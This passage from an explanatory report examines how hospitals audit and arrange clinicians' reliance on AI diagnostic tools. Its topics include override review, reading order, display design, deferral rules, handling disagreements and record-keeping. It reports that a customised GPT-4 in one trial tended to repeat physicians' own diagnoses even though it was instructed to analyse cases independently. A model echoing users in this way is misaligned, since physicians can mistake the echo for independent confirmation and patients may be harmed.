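Sánchez recommends evaluating unaided tests as a safety measure but describes this as his own proposal, which still needs prospective validation. Even if AI use did not erode radiologists' skills, a hospital would have good reason to test whether they can work without the software, because it can fail overnight.

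### Reviewing overrides

Hospitals can also learn from cases where clinicians rejected the tool's advice. For each override, the record should include the software version, its output, the clinician's decision and a short reason. Staff then add the best available final diagnosis, and the clinician sees which of her overrides were right.

Override records can't measure over-reliance on their own, because a clinician who accepts wrong advice doesn't create one. The three clinicians in the earlier 200-case example show how misleading this can be:

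| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 18 | 44 | 96 |
| Correct overrides | 10 (56%) | 28 (64%) | 36 (38%) |
| Advice accepted | 182 | 156 | 104 |
| Accepted advice that was wrong | 30 (16%) | 12 (8%) | 4 (4%) |

A accepted 30 wrong suggestions and B only 12, yet A looks nearly as good as B when they are judged only by overrides, and C looks like the obvious problem. To find the wrong suggestions that were accepted, the hospital has to check a sample of the cases in which clinicians agreed with the tool.

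The sample of accepted results should be random, because staff who review only the cases that somebody later questioned will find mostly errors that caused visible harm. A second radiologist can reread the sampled scans without seeing the tool's output or the first report. This takes time, so a small department might check 20 accepted results a month and pool them over a year.

A form that requires clinicians to type a reason only when they reject advice could also encourage them to accept it, especially at the end of a long shift, because accepting takes less effort. Sánchez cites a 2026 article by Sokol recommending that clinicians record their reasons for both accepting and rejecting advice. Doing this for every scan would be a heavy burden, but a hospital could ask for reasons in a random sample of acceptances and rejections.

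No trial has shown that reviewing overrides makes clinicians more selective. Sánchez treats override rates as another proposal that needs testing, and *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, a 2026 vignette study, suggests audits or feedback to physicians but tested neither. A hospital could fill part of this gap by sending half of its radiologists individual reports on their overrides for six months, then giving all of its radiologists the same archived cases, some with wrong AI advice.

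## Arranging the reading and presenting the advice

A department can also change how clinicians rely on a tool without retraining anyone. It can choose when the advice appears, what the screen shows, what a clinician has to do before signing, and whether the tool handles some cases alone.

### Before or after the first opinion

The usual argument for second reading is that wrong advice has less influence on clinicians who have already recorded an opinion. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test with specialists, in which 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray, and eight saw it only after giving a provisional answer.

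When the AI flagged a finding, the concurrent readers reported it 71% of the time and the second readers 65%. The table shows accuracy on findings that radiologists usually agree on, where the reference diagnosis is most reliable.

| | Concurrent reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Concurrent readers did 2 points better when the AI was right and 4 points worse when it was wrong. At these rates, concurrent reading produces more correct answers if the AI is right on more than two thirds of findings, which almost any tool on sale would be. But with 19 participants, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

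The second readers changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's output, and they revised only about 5% of those that conflicted with it. Yet the AI was right on 94% of all findings, compared with 90% for the second readers and 91% for the concurrent readers. Second readers who disagreed with the AI were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Giving a provisional answer seems to have reduced over-reliance partly by reducing reliance of every kind. It did not add time, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray.

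With language models, whether physicians consult the model before or after answering alone seems to matter little for overall scores. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 US physicians to consult a customised GPT-4 either from the start or after answering alone. Those who consulted it from the start averaged 85%. The others averaged 75% alone and 82% after consulting it, which left a difference of 3.0 points between the groups (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who had the model from the start scored 8.9 points higher. They took 631 seconds per case, while the other group took 688, or 723 once the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, so the trial mostly tested how physicians use good advice.

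The trial also found that the program tended to repeat physicians' diagnoses when it was given them, a problem that image-reading software doesn't have. The second group pasted their own answers into the program along with the case. Although the program was instructed to analyse the case independently, in a sample of 58 cases its suggestions included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it answered first. A physician could easily mistake this repetition for confirmation. The software should therefore generate its answer from the case alone, before anyone enters the physician's opinion.

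There is less evidence from real clinics. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, specialists received a chatbot's assessment before seeing the patient. A classifier could not tell their notes from those of specialists without the chatbot. The paper calls this compelling evidence that specialists did not simply adopt the chatbot's content. That seems too strong, because a specialist who copied a sound assessment would write much the same notes as one who reached it alone, and a few copied errors would barely change the average.

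Neither order is clearly more accurate, but second reading makes reliance easier to measure. The order may also affect how jurors later judge a radiologist. Triage software allows no choice, because the alert has to arrive before the reading.

### What the screen shows

The simplest display is a label, such as a flag. Fogliato's participants saw a confidence score for each finding, plus a red triangle if the score was 60% or higher. Concurrent readers reported 20% of findings that scored 55% to 59%, but 48% of those that scored 60% to 65%. For second readers, the share rose from 25% to 40%. The scores in the two ranges hardly differ, so the triangle probably caused most of the increase. Showing a probability beside a flag therefore doesn't ensure that clinicians use the probability.

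A probability shown alone avoids this jump, but helps only if the model is well calibrated. The researchers warned participants that the scores might not match real frequencies. A hospital with enough cases could instead display its own figures, for example that 40 of the last 100 scans with a similar score had a bleed. Inexperienced clinicians may still defer to the number. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more senior residents had far lower odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), though the study had only 20 residents and used written cases instead of images.

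A marked region gives the clinician a specific place to look. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their assessment of a mammogram after seeing the AI's output. When they changed the category, they were about equally likely to cite an overlooked finding, greater trust in the AI than in themselves, or other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A changed category may come from a second look at the image, but a change in confidence alone may be only reassurance, and a reassured resident is less likely to ask a senior colleague. Marks can also draw attention away from the rest of the image, where the tool may have missed something.

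Explanations help mainly when they let a clinician check the answer. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) reviews research that reached this conclusion and notes that explanations can raise users' confidence without improving their accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. That would fit Jabbour and colleagues' finding that highlighting areas of an image did little to protect clinicians from a biased model.

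Suppose a program explains a flag on a head CT by pointing to a bright crescent, 3 mm thick, on slices 14 to 17. The radiologist can open those slices and check whether it is there. If the program instead writes that the density and location are typical of a recent bleed, it has only restated its conclusion more persuasively. An explanation can also mislead by omission, even if every statement in it is true. For example, a language model might list five facts that support migraine and leave out the blood thinner recorded in the patient's notes.

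One way to reduce this risk is to also show the evidence against the answer. The survey *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a language-model system that passes uncertain cases to a clinician with the main reasons for and against the diagnosis. The clinician can then check the reasons on both sides, although the model could still leave out the decisive fact.

### Warnings that the advice may be wrong

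The trial mentioned earlier, with 72 AI-trained physicians, tested a warning as a behavioural nudge (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, preprint posted on 2 June 2026). Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

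The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group first saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical benchmarks, then a percentage rating of each recommendation with a red, orange or green light. This group's diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

According to the copy of the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it is at or above that accuracy but below 100%, and green only at 100%. With a benchmark accuracy of 85%, for example, an average of 70% would turn the light red and an average of 91% would turn it orange. GPT-5.1 also wrote the recommendations,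 so only two of the three ratings come from other models.

If the warning made no difference when the advice was sound, the average gain of 7.6 points implies a gain of about 15 points on the three cases with errors. But the average doesn't show whether physicians became more selective or just more suspicious of all the advice. General suspicion does less harm when half of the advice is wrong than it would in practice. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the light only together.

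Two details of the registration, as reproduced by Syfrah (2026), call for further caution. The top diagnosis earns up to 18 points and each other item at most one, so a modest number of changed diagnoses could produce much of the difference. The planned sample was also 50 participants, whereas the study had 72. There may be an ordinary reason, such as easy recruitment, but adding participants after looking at early results would make the evidence weaker than it appears.

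The larger problem is that the three rating models may make the same mistakes. Averaging their ratings helps most when their mistakes differ. If each model independently missed 20% of serious errors, all three would miss the same error less than 1% of the time. If they always missed the same errors, all three would miss 20%, and the average would be no safer than a single rating.

Real language models fall somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and those from the same developer. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models acting as judges, and the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), gives the same figure, and about 2.1 for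 three models with the same correlation. The problem can be worse on hard questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which used legal rather than medical questions, found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

When the rating models share an error, the physician sees a wrong diagnosis beside a high percentage and an orange or even green light, which could be more harmful than no rating. The trial probably included few such cases, because people had planted the errors and GPT-5.1 was rating text that it might never have written. A real error is one that GPT-5.1 wrote itself, and it may well give that error a high rating too. Before adopting such a light, a hospital should collect wrong recommendations that the model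 itself produced and count how many turn the light red.

It should also count how often correct advice gets a red light. Because the cut-off is the model's average accuracy, correct advice on harder cases could often trigger a red light. Clinicians who see many unnecessary warnings may start to ignore them all, which is known as alert fatigue. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* notes that interruptions, including AI alerts, fragment physicians' work and lead to workarounds and errors.

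### Required steps

A department can instead require clinicians to do something before they accept advice. Fogliato and colleagues review experiments in which the advice appeared only on request or after a delay. People relied on the AI less and performed better, but they took longer. Most research of this kind used lay participants, whose routines may be less established than those of radiologists.

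Physicians in Everett's second group first answered alone. They then received a summary of where they and the model agreed and disagreed, with criticism of both, and had to revise or keep each answer. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Physicians in Goh and colleagues' earlier trial had worked on the same cases with an ordinary version of GPT-4 and gained little. The summary may have helped, but Everett's participants also had more experience with AI. Only 8% were using generative AI for the first time, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. To isolate the summary's effect, researchers would have to give physicians the same model with and without it. The model omitted the summary in 10% of the second group's cases, so software that depends on such a step needs to check that it has appeared.

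Time limits how often a department can require a reflection step. In Geneva, spending 30 seconds on each of the 2,153 head CTs would have taken 18 hours over three months. Requiring the step only for the roughly 380 flagged scans would have taken about 3 hours but skipped all 53 bleeds that the program missed. With second reading, the software could require the step only when the radiologist's first opinion conflicts with the tool's output. That would cover bleeds that the tool missed and the radiologist noticed, but not those that both missed.

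### Rules that decide who handles a case

All of these arrangements leave every case with a clinician, but a department could let the tool handle some cases alone. In *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis*, an early example from 2019, software handled more than half of the test cases, diagnosing pneumonia without a radiologist when its confidence was high. A group of radiologists handled the rest. The combination was more accurate than either the software or the radiologists alone.

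High confidence isn't always a good reason to leave a case with the tool, because clinicians may do even better on such cases. CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) is a method that compares the two directly. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, first described it in a preprint, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2023. It works in four steps:

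1. Developers collect past cases and record the tool's confidence score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis for each.
2. They estimate how often the clinicians were right at each score, separately for patients with and without the disease. Cases with the disease are scarce, so the method smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores.
3. They choose how to weigh sensitivity against specificity, then find the scores at which the clinicians' decisions give better results than the tool's.
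4. When a new patient's score falls in one of those ranges, clinicians read the case without AI. Otherwise the tool's result stands.

Suppose that 100 past mammograms scored between 60% and 70%, high enough for the tool to call all of them cancer. Ten of the women had cancer and 90 did not. Radiologists had found 7 of the 10 cancers and cleared 81 of the 90 healthy women. Sending these cases to radiologists would miss 3 cancers and avoid 81 false alarms, or 27 false alarms avoided for each cancer missed. Whether to do so depends on how many false alarms the department considers as bad as one missed cancer, which the data cannot determine. A department that put the number at 20 would send the cases to radiologists, and one that put it at 50 would leave them with the tool.

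The researchers applied CoDoC to past readings of mammograms from 25,856 British women. Specificity was 96.9%, compared with 96.1% for the usual reading by two people, and sensitivity was about the same. These figures imply about a fifth fewer false positives, although the preprint's summary gives 25%. The summary also reports a 66% reduction in clinicians' workload.

Google DeepMind (2023), which helped develop CoDoC, describes the settings as hypothetical, and the rule did not affect any of these women's care. The radiologists in the data also read every mammogram. If they saw only the cases the tool passed on, they might read more carefully or get tired sooner, in which case the estimates from step 2 would no longer hold.

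Not every tool has a useful confidence score. Dvijotham and colleagues tested five commercial tools that look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of them. For the other two, no rule based on the score could have produced a significant improvement. A score is of little use for dividing cases if the tool errs equally often at every score.

Later systems use the same idea. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applied a similar rule to liver scarring and reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis (severe scarring) and the software at diagnosing early scarring, so dividing the cases between them could help. Pedemonte, Tsue and colleagues (2024), in *A Semiautonomous Deep Learning System to Reduce False Positives in Screening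 Mammography*, evaluated a more cautious version in which the software only picks out mammograms that are not suspicious. It can therefore miss cancers but can't add false alarms.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) adds a third option, in which a radiologist reads the case with the tool's advice. The study used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without AI. The tool alone was right on 92.0% of answers, radiologists alone on 91.9% and radiologists with the tool on 92.3%. A rule that chose only between the tool and an unaided radiologist matched the tool's 92.0%. With all three options, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and radiologists handled 38% of cases.

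The rule did just as well when its only input was the disease in question, which reduces it to a fixed list assigning each of 14 diseases to the tool, the radiologist or both. Such a large gain from such a simple rule needs confirmation elsewhere. The researchers had combined the readings of up to ten radiologists and treated them as one reader's, so the list might not suit any individual radiologist. They found a gain again when they repeated the experiment on two larger sets of X-rays, but they had to simulate how radiologists would respond to the advice.

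A hospital that adopts a rule also has to maintain it. The same score may mean something different after a software update, and new radiologists may have different strengths. The hospital would then need its own clinicians to read fresh cases, including cases that the rule would normally leave to the tool.

Departments can combine most of these arrangements, and each can fail in its own way.

| Choice | Main benefit | Cost in time | Typical failure |
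|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent reading | Clinicians use more of the tool's correct advice | Little | Wrong advice shapes the first opinion |
| Second reading | Records an independent first opinion | None in Fogliato's study; about 1 to 1.5 minutes per case in Everett's | Clinicians ignore good advice; a language model echoes their answer |
| Flag | Quick to read | Almost none | Borderline results look certain |
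| Probability | Shows degrees of suspicion | Little, after local testing | The figure doesn't match real frequencies |
| Marked region | Easy to check | Seconds per mark | Clinicians search less carefully elsewhere |
| Written explanation | Can expose a mistake if clinicians can check it | Reading and checking | Persuasive reasons for a wrong answer |
| Warning light | Scores 7.6 points higher in one preprint | Little per case | Rating models share the error; alert fatigue from false warnings |
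| Required reflection | Less automatic acceptance | 18 hours per 2,153 scans at 30 seconds each | Clinicians complete the step without thinking, or find workarounds |
| Rule that assigns cases | Fewer cases for clinicians to read | Saves reading time but needs setting up and retesting | The score doesn't reveal the tool's errors; the rule goes out of date |

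## Handling a disagreement in a single case

Under any reading arrangement, a radiologist will sometimes see no bleed where the tool has flagged one, or see a bleed the tool has not flagged. She then has to decide what to do for the patient, sometimes within minutes.

Written procedures for that decision seem uncommon, although nobody appears to have surveyed hospitals about them. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 11 proposed building in ways to contest or override a tool, and 6 proposed governance frameworks covering matters such as escalation. These are counts of research papers, so they are only a rough guide to what hospitals do.

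Professional bodies mostly tell departments how to prepare for disagreements and learn from them. The American College of Radiology approved its first practice parameter (a formal guidance document) on imaging AI in May 2026, according to Awesome Capital's blog post *American College of Radiology issues AI practice parameters* (2026). An earlier draft, available online as *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, says practices may monitor how often users override a tool and should consider whether radiologists report their agreement or disagreement with its output. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' guidance *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) advises departments to track disagreement rates, train staff to recognise when to override a tool, and discuss AI errors at learning meetings. Neither college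 gives the radiologist steps to follow in a single case.

In October 2026, the AMA released a non-binding framework for agentic AI that performs clinical functions. According to Kallur's summary, providers should define what the AI may do and what oversight it needs, which is also a decision for the whole institution.

Some hospitals review disagreements after the radiologist has reported. At the US health system Northwell, expert radiologists adjudicate disagreements about pulmonary embolism and the department amends the report if necessary, according to AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*. Health Imaging's *Natural language processing can limit report discrepancies between AI and radiologists* describes a department that used software to find CT reports that conflicted with the AI's output or were written by radiologists who had not looked at it.

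Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston has a stricter rule for disagreements between radiologists. According to Radiology Business, a radiologist whose second opinion differs from a colleague's report must notify the colleague, who must acknowledge the notice. A hospital could adapt this rule for AI tools by having the software confirm that the radiologist has seen a conflicting flag before she signs the report.

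### A procedure in seven steps

The following procedure draws on this guidance and on the evidence about reliance. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Check that the tool analysed the right patient's images, and that it is meant for this kind of patient and finding. In a hypothetical case in the Royal College's guidance, a child with a brain bleed waits several hours for a report because the hospital's triage tool does not cover children. The radiographer who took the scan noticed the bleed but assumed the tool would move it up the list. If a case falls outside the tool's intended use, the radiologist should disregard the output, including a missing flag.
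2. Look again at the specific finding on the original images, with the tool's marks switched off. Compare it with earlier scans, and check the tool's label for known weaknesses. The college gives the example of a tool that can't detect nodules next to the mediastinum, the central part of the chest between the lungs.
3. Weigh what the clinician knows and the tool does not, such as symptoms, blood tests and earlier illnesses. Only information that bears on the disputed finding should count. A patient's blood thinner makes a bleed more likely, so it supports a flag. General distrust of the tool is not a reason to reject one, because the tool's measured error rate already reflects its mistakes.
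4. Judge how much harm each possible error would do and how long the decision can wait.
5. Decide, order a further test or ask a colleague. A test is the better choice if it can answer the question at little risk. A colleague is more useful when the difficulty is how to interpret the existing images, and should read them before hearing either opinion.
6. Record the decision and the reason for it.
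7. Report the case if a fault in the tool might explain the disagreement.

### An emergency scan, a lung nodule and a list of diagnoses

In the case of the man on blood thinners who arrived confused after a fall, the tool flags a small bright patch that the radiologist thinks is calcium. She can measure its density, because calcium is usually denser than fresh blood, and look for the same patch on an earlier scan. Published figures from Geneva imply that about 6% of patients had a bleed when the program flagged the scan and the resident saw none. The rate may be higher for a confused man on blood thinners.

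Missing a bleed would be the worse error, but reversing the patient's blood thinner unnecessarily could let a clot form. If the radiologist still can't tell whether there is a bleed after a second look, she can phone a colleague, warn the emergency physician that the result is provisional, and suggest a repeat scan in a few hours. The written record can wait until she has made those calls.

A radiologist has much more time when an outpatient has a possible lung nodule. If the tool marks a 6 mm spot on a chest CT and she thinks it is a blood vessel seen end-on, she can get scans from another hospital, ask about smoking and earlier cancers, or discuss the case at the next departmental meeting. A follow-up scan in a few months would show whether the spot has grown, and it carries far less risk than a biopsy.

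If the disagreement is about growth, the clinician should also check that the same software version made both measurements. The Royal College's guidance includes a case study on how an update to a nodule-measuring tool affected its results.

A language model's list of possible diagnoses needs different handling, because the physician and the model can both be partly right. For example, the physician may favour migraine while the model lists a brain bleed first and migraine third. To check that the tool had the right patient and purpose, she can reread what she typed, since she may have left out that the patient takes a blood thinner. For each dangerous diagnosis she had not considered, she can then ask which symptom, sign or simple test would distinguish it from her own.

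Asking the model to reconsider is a poor way to settle a disagreement, because the customised GPT-4 in Everett and colleagues' trial often repeated the diagnoses physicians gave it. The clinician also has no local error rate for the model's list of diagnoses, so she can't calculate how much weight to give its ranking. She can more safely use the list to prompt further questions and ask a colleague to assess the case without seeing it.

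### How likely is the disease after a disagreement?

When a tool's error rates are known, the clinician can estimate the probability that the patient has the disease. Suppose 10% of patients have the disease. A clinician with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity reads a scan as negative, and a tool with 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity flags it.

The odds of disease start at 1 to 9. The clinician's negative reading multiplies them by (1 − 0.8)/0.9, or 0.22. The tool's flag multiplies them by 0.9/(1 − 0.85), or 6. The resulting odds are 4 to 27, a probability of about 13%.

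This calculation assumes that the clinician and the tool make their errors independently. But a bleed that is hard for one to detect is often hard for the other. The Geneva program caught 84% of all bleeds but only six of the twelve that residents missed. If their errors had been independent, the chance of the program catching six or fewer of those twelve would have been under 1%.

Suppose instead that, among patients the tool flags, the clinician reads 12% of those with the disease and 70% of those without it as negative. If her errors were independent of the tool's, these figures would be 20% and 90%. Her overall accuracy stays the same, but she now tends to see disease where the tool does, whether or not it is there. When the tool flags a patient and she reads the scan as negative, the probability of disease now falls to about 10%, the same as before either of them read the scan.

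| Per 10,000 patients | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tool positive, clinician negative | 180 of 1,395 have the disease (13%) | 108 of 1,053 (10%) |
| Tool negative, clinician positive | 80 of 845 (9%) | 8 of 503 (2%) |
| Both positive | 720 of 855 (84%) | 792 of 1,197 (66%) |
| Both negative | 20 of 6,905 (0.3%) | 92 of 7,247 (1.3%) |

A different pattern of overlap could raise the 13% instead of lowering it. A hospital can use its silent trial to find out which pattern it has, by counting how often clinicians read flagged scans as negative in patients with the disease and in patients without it. The figures apply only to opinions that clinicians form before seeing the tool's output.

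Whether a 10% or 13% probability of disease justifies a further test depends on how harmful each error would be. If missing the disease is k times as bad as doing an unnecessary test, and the test is conclusive, testing is worthwhile when the probability exceeds 1/(k + 1). For a fairly harmless test, such as a repeat scan, k might be 19 and the threshold 5%, so the clinician should test under either assumption. For a biopsy that can injure the patient, k might be 3 and the threshold 25%, so she should not go straight to biopsy under either assumption.

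The difference between 13% and 10% matters only if the threshold lies between them, as it does when k is 8 and the threshold is 11%. Clinicians rarely know k or the overlap precisely enough to separate such cases, so near the threshold it makes sense to look for a safer test or, if the patient can wait, to watch for changes.

### Does a tool's disagreement oblige a second opinion?

Philosophers have debated whether a clinician should treat an AI tool as a peer, whose judgement on the same evidence deserves equal weight. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, start from disagreements between doctors, where a physician who rejects a peer's diagnosis must justify doing so and the two can settle the matter by exchanging reasons.

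Kempt and Nagel argue that a diagnostic tool, even if it is as accurate as a doctor, is not a peer because it can't give reasons that a physician could challenge. When the tool disagrees with the physician in charge, she must still either accept a recommendation she can't confirm or reject it without being able to explain adequately why it is wrong.

Under a proposed "rule of disagreement", a physician needs no further opinion if the tool confirms her diagnosis, but asks another physician if its output differs too much from hers. This reduces the number of human second opinions needed, and a person remains responsible for every diagnosis.

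Jongsma and Sand reply in *Agree to disagree* that a physician must justify her diagnosis as much when the tool agrees with it as when it disagrees. The calculation above supports them, since with overlapping errors a third of the patients whom both the clinician and the tool classify as ill are healthy.

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) also criticises two alternatives to the second opinion. One is for clinicians to defer to the tool, for instance because its training draws on the judgement of many experts. The other is for them to overrule it, for instance when they can't verify its output.

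Pozzi and colleagues test all three approaches on an invented case. A 75-year-old with a history of intestinal bleeding has a small clot in the lungs. The tool recommends a full dose of blood thinner, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. Clinical guidelines don't settle the question, and the patient is worried about bleeding.

Here the doctor and the tool agree on the diagnosis but not on what to do about it. A second physician could catch an oversight, but can't decide for the patient how much risk of bleeding is acceptable. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that clinicians should first identify the kind of disagreement, and that any of the three approaches may then be appropriate.

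Clinicians differ in how they view AI diagnostic tools. In the interview study *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, some participants compared a melanoma tool's second opinion to one from a more expert colleague, while others compared it to one from a peer or a less expert colleague.

Whether the tool counts as a peer probably matters less than many people think. A blood test gives no reasons either, yet a doctor doesn't ignore an unexpected potassium result. She considers whether the sample was faulty and whether the result fits the patient, and may repeat the test. An AI tool's output deserves similar treatment, in proportion to its accuracy, so a radiologist who disagrees with it needs to look again. A second opinion is worthwhile only if she is still unsure afterwards and the answer could change the patient's care.

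It also doesn't follow that the clinician should always prevail. In a consultation draft, *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, the Royal College of Radiologists states that radiologists keep medicolegal responsibility for interpretation whether or not they use AI. The clinician therefore has the final say, but her first opinion may still be wrong. If she never changed her mind, the clinician in the example would miss 200 of the 1,000 patients with the disease, including between 108 and 180 whom the tool had flagged.

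Always deferring to the tool would reduce missed cases to 100 but raise false alarms from 900 to 1,350. In both kinds of disagreement in the table, the negative reading is usually right, because the disease is uncommon. If half the patients had the disease and the errors were independent, a flag that the clinician rejected would be right 57% of the time.

### Asking a colleague only after a disagreement

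Kempt and Nagel's rule makes agreeing with the tool easier than disagreeing. A tired radiologist at three in the morning can finish the case by accepting the tool's output, but if she rejects it, she has to wake a colleague. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), a summary of their argument, Kempt and Nagel concede that a physician could look at the tool's diagnosis first and fit her own to it. They think that professional ethics and a tool that only responds to the physician's diagnosis can together deal with this problem.

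Locking in the physician's first opinion would help, but it is not enough, because she could still adopt the tool's answer as her final opinion and the disagreement would disappear. A department that adopts the rule should therefore compare the tool's output with her first opinion, not her final one.

The rule also fails to catch errors that the clinician and the tool share. Suppose that a colleague reads every case in which the two disagree, and is always right. If errors are independent, the colleague reads 2,240 of the 10,000 cases in the table, and 155 wrong diagnoses remain, including 20 missed cases of disease. If errors overlap, the colleague reads only 1,556 cases, and 497 wrong diagnoses remain, including 92 missed cases. The department would see fewer disagreements and might conclude that there was no problem, although more wrong diagnoses had gone unquestioned.

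Rereading a random 5% of the cases that the radiologist and the tool both called negative would add about 360 scans to read and find about 5 of the 92 missed cases. This sample can't protect most patients, but it can show that they both miss some of the same cases. A radiologist should also ask for help whenever she is unsure and an error would be serious, even if the tool agrees with her.

Asking a colleague about every disagreement would also take considerable staff time, because in this example 16% to 22% of all cases would need a second reading. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, notes that a second physician's review takes resources and may introduce its own subjectivity. She suggests automatic escalation to human review in high-stakes settings such as emergency care or oncology, particularly when the tool indicates low confidence or high risk.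 A department could involve a colleague only when the disagreement remains after the clinician looks again, or when it judges the finding too dangerous to leave to one person. Screening programmes that send disagreements to arbitration face a similar choice for thousands of patients at once.

### Recording an override

A record lets the next doctor see what the radiologist considered, and lets the department learn whether she was right. It also matters if the patient sues. Berz argues that English courts may draw inferences against a clinician or hospital that failed to keep records it had a duty to keep, and that clinicians should record how they weighed the AI's advice. Kusterbeck quotes a US lawyer who similarly advises emergency physicians to document their reasons when they disagree with a computer's reading of a heart tracing.

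But keeping the tool's rejected output on file may discourage clinicians from rejecting it. The ICE Community describes an experiment in which radiologists were less likely to follow a wrong suggestion if they knew that disagreeing would delete it from the patient's file. This finding covers only wrong suggestions. If deletion also makes radiologists more likely to reject correct ones, part of the benefit would be lost.

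Carey (2026) reports in *ECR* that radiologists at the European Congress of Radiology in March 2026 had a related worry that others could use a recorded disagreement against them. Deleting the tool's output would remove this pressure, but it would also remove the evidence needed to find the tool's faults. It seems better to keep the output and make overriding it routine, with a note that takes about a minute to write. The note below is an invented example.

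| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scan and tool | CT head, adult, 02:05. Bleed detection program, version 4.2, within intended use |
| First opinion | 02:14, no bleed |
| Tool's output | Opened 02:15. Suspected bleed, left frontal lobe, slices 21–22 |
| Second look | 4 mm bright spot at that site. Same size and position on CT from March 2024. Density about 150 HU |
| Decision | Old calcium, no new bleed. I reject the flag |
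| Remaining doubt and plan | Low suspicion. Phoned the emergency physician at 02:20. Repeat CT if he becomes drowsier or weaker |
| Possible tool fault | None. Single false flag, now in the department's log |

HU stands for Hounsfield units, the CT density scale, on which fresh blood usually measures below 100. The entry for the second look is the most important because another radiologist can check it. Writing only "Disagree with AI" would give that radiologist nothing to check. The radiologist should write the note before learning the outcome and add later information as a separate, dated entry. In Geneva, the program raised about 100 false flags in three months, or little more than one a day, so a full note for each would have been manageable.

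### Reporting a suspected fault

A single false flag is usually an ordinary error of the kind described on the tool's label. A radiologist has better reason to suspect a fault if the output belongs to another patient, the tool skipped part of the scan, or the same mistake keeps appearing after an update. The Royal College describes a site where a routine upgrade to the mammography software tripled the share of women flagged by the AI tool, to nearly 50%, and staff had to reset the tool's threshold.

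British staff can report an incident through their hospital's system and to the Yellow Card scheme of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, the UK's device regulator. The college counts an event as an incident if it injured or nearly injured someone, or if it affected a patient's treatment or diagnosis. Less serious disagreements still belong in the department's log, where a pattern may emerge. For example, if the disagreement rate for collapsed lungs rose from 3% to 8% over two audits, the college suggests reviewing the affected cases and monitoring the tool more closely until staff understand the cause.

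Few of these cases seem to reach the makers. Hugh Harvey, a radiologist whom Carey quotes, estimates that radiologists may see discrepancies in as many as 5% to 10% of their reports, many of them harmless. He doubts that a busy radiologist will search a manual for an email address to report one case, and wants vendors to let users report cases from within the reading software. In January 2026 the Royal College of Radiologists called for a single national monitoring system with a simple way to flag errors.

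Harvey also points out that if every radiologist in a department keeps disagreeing with a tool, the tool probably has a problem, whereas if only one does, the problem may be with that radiologist. The number of disagreements can't confirm either explanation, because the lone radiologist may be the only one checking the tool's output. Somebody has to review the cases in which the tool's output was rejected and find out whether the radiologist or the tool was right.

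## Disagreement rules in breast cancer screening

Breast screening programmes settle thousands of disagreements a year, so they use fixed rules instead of leaving each one to whoever is on duty. The largest trials of AI diagnostic tools also took place in these programmes, and they tested different rules for settling disagreements.

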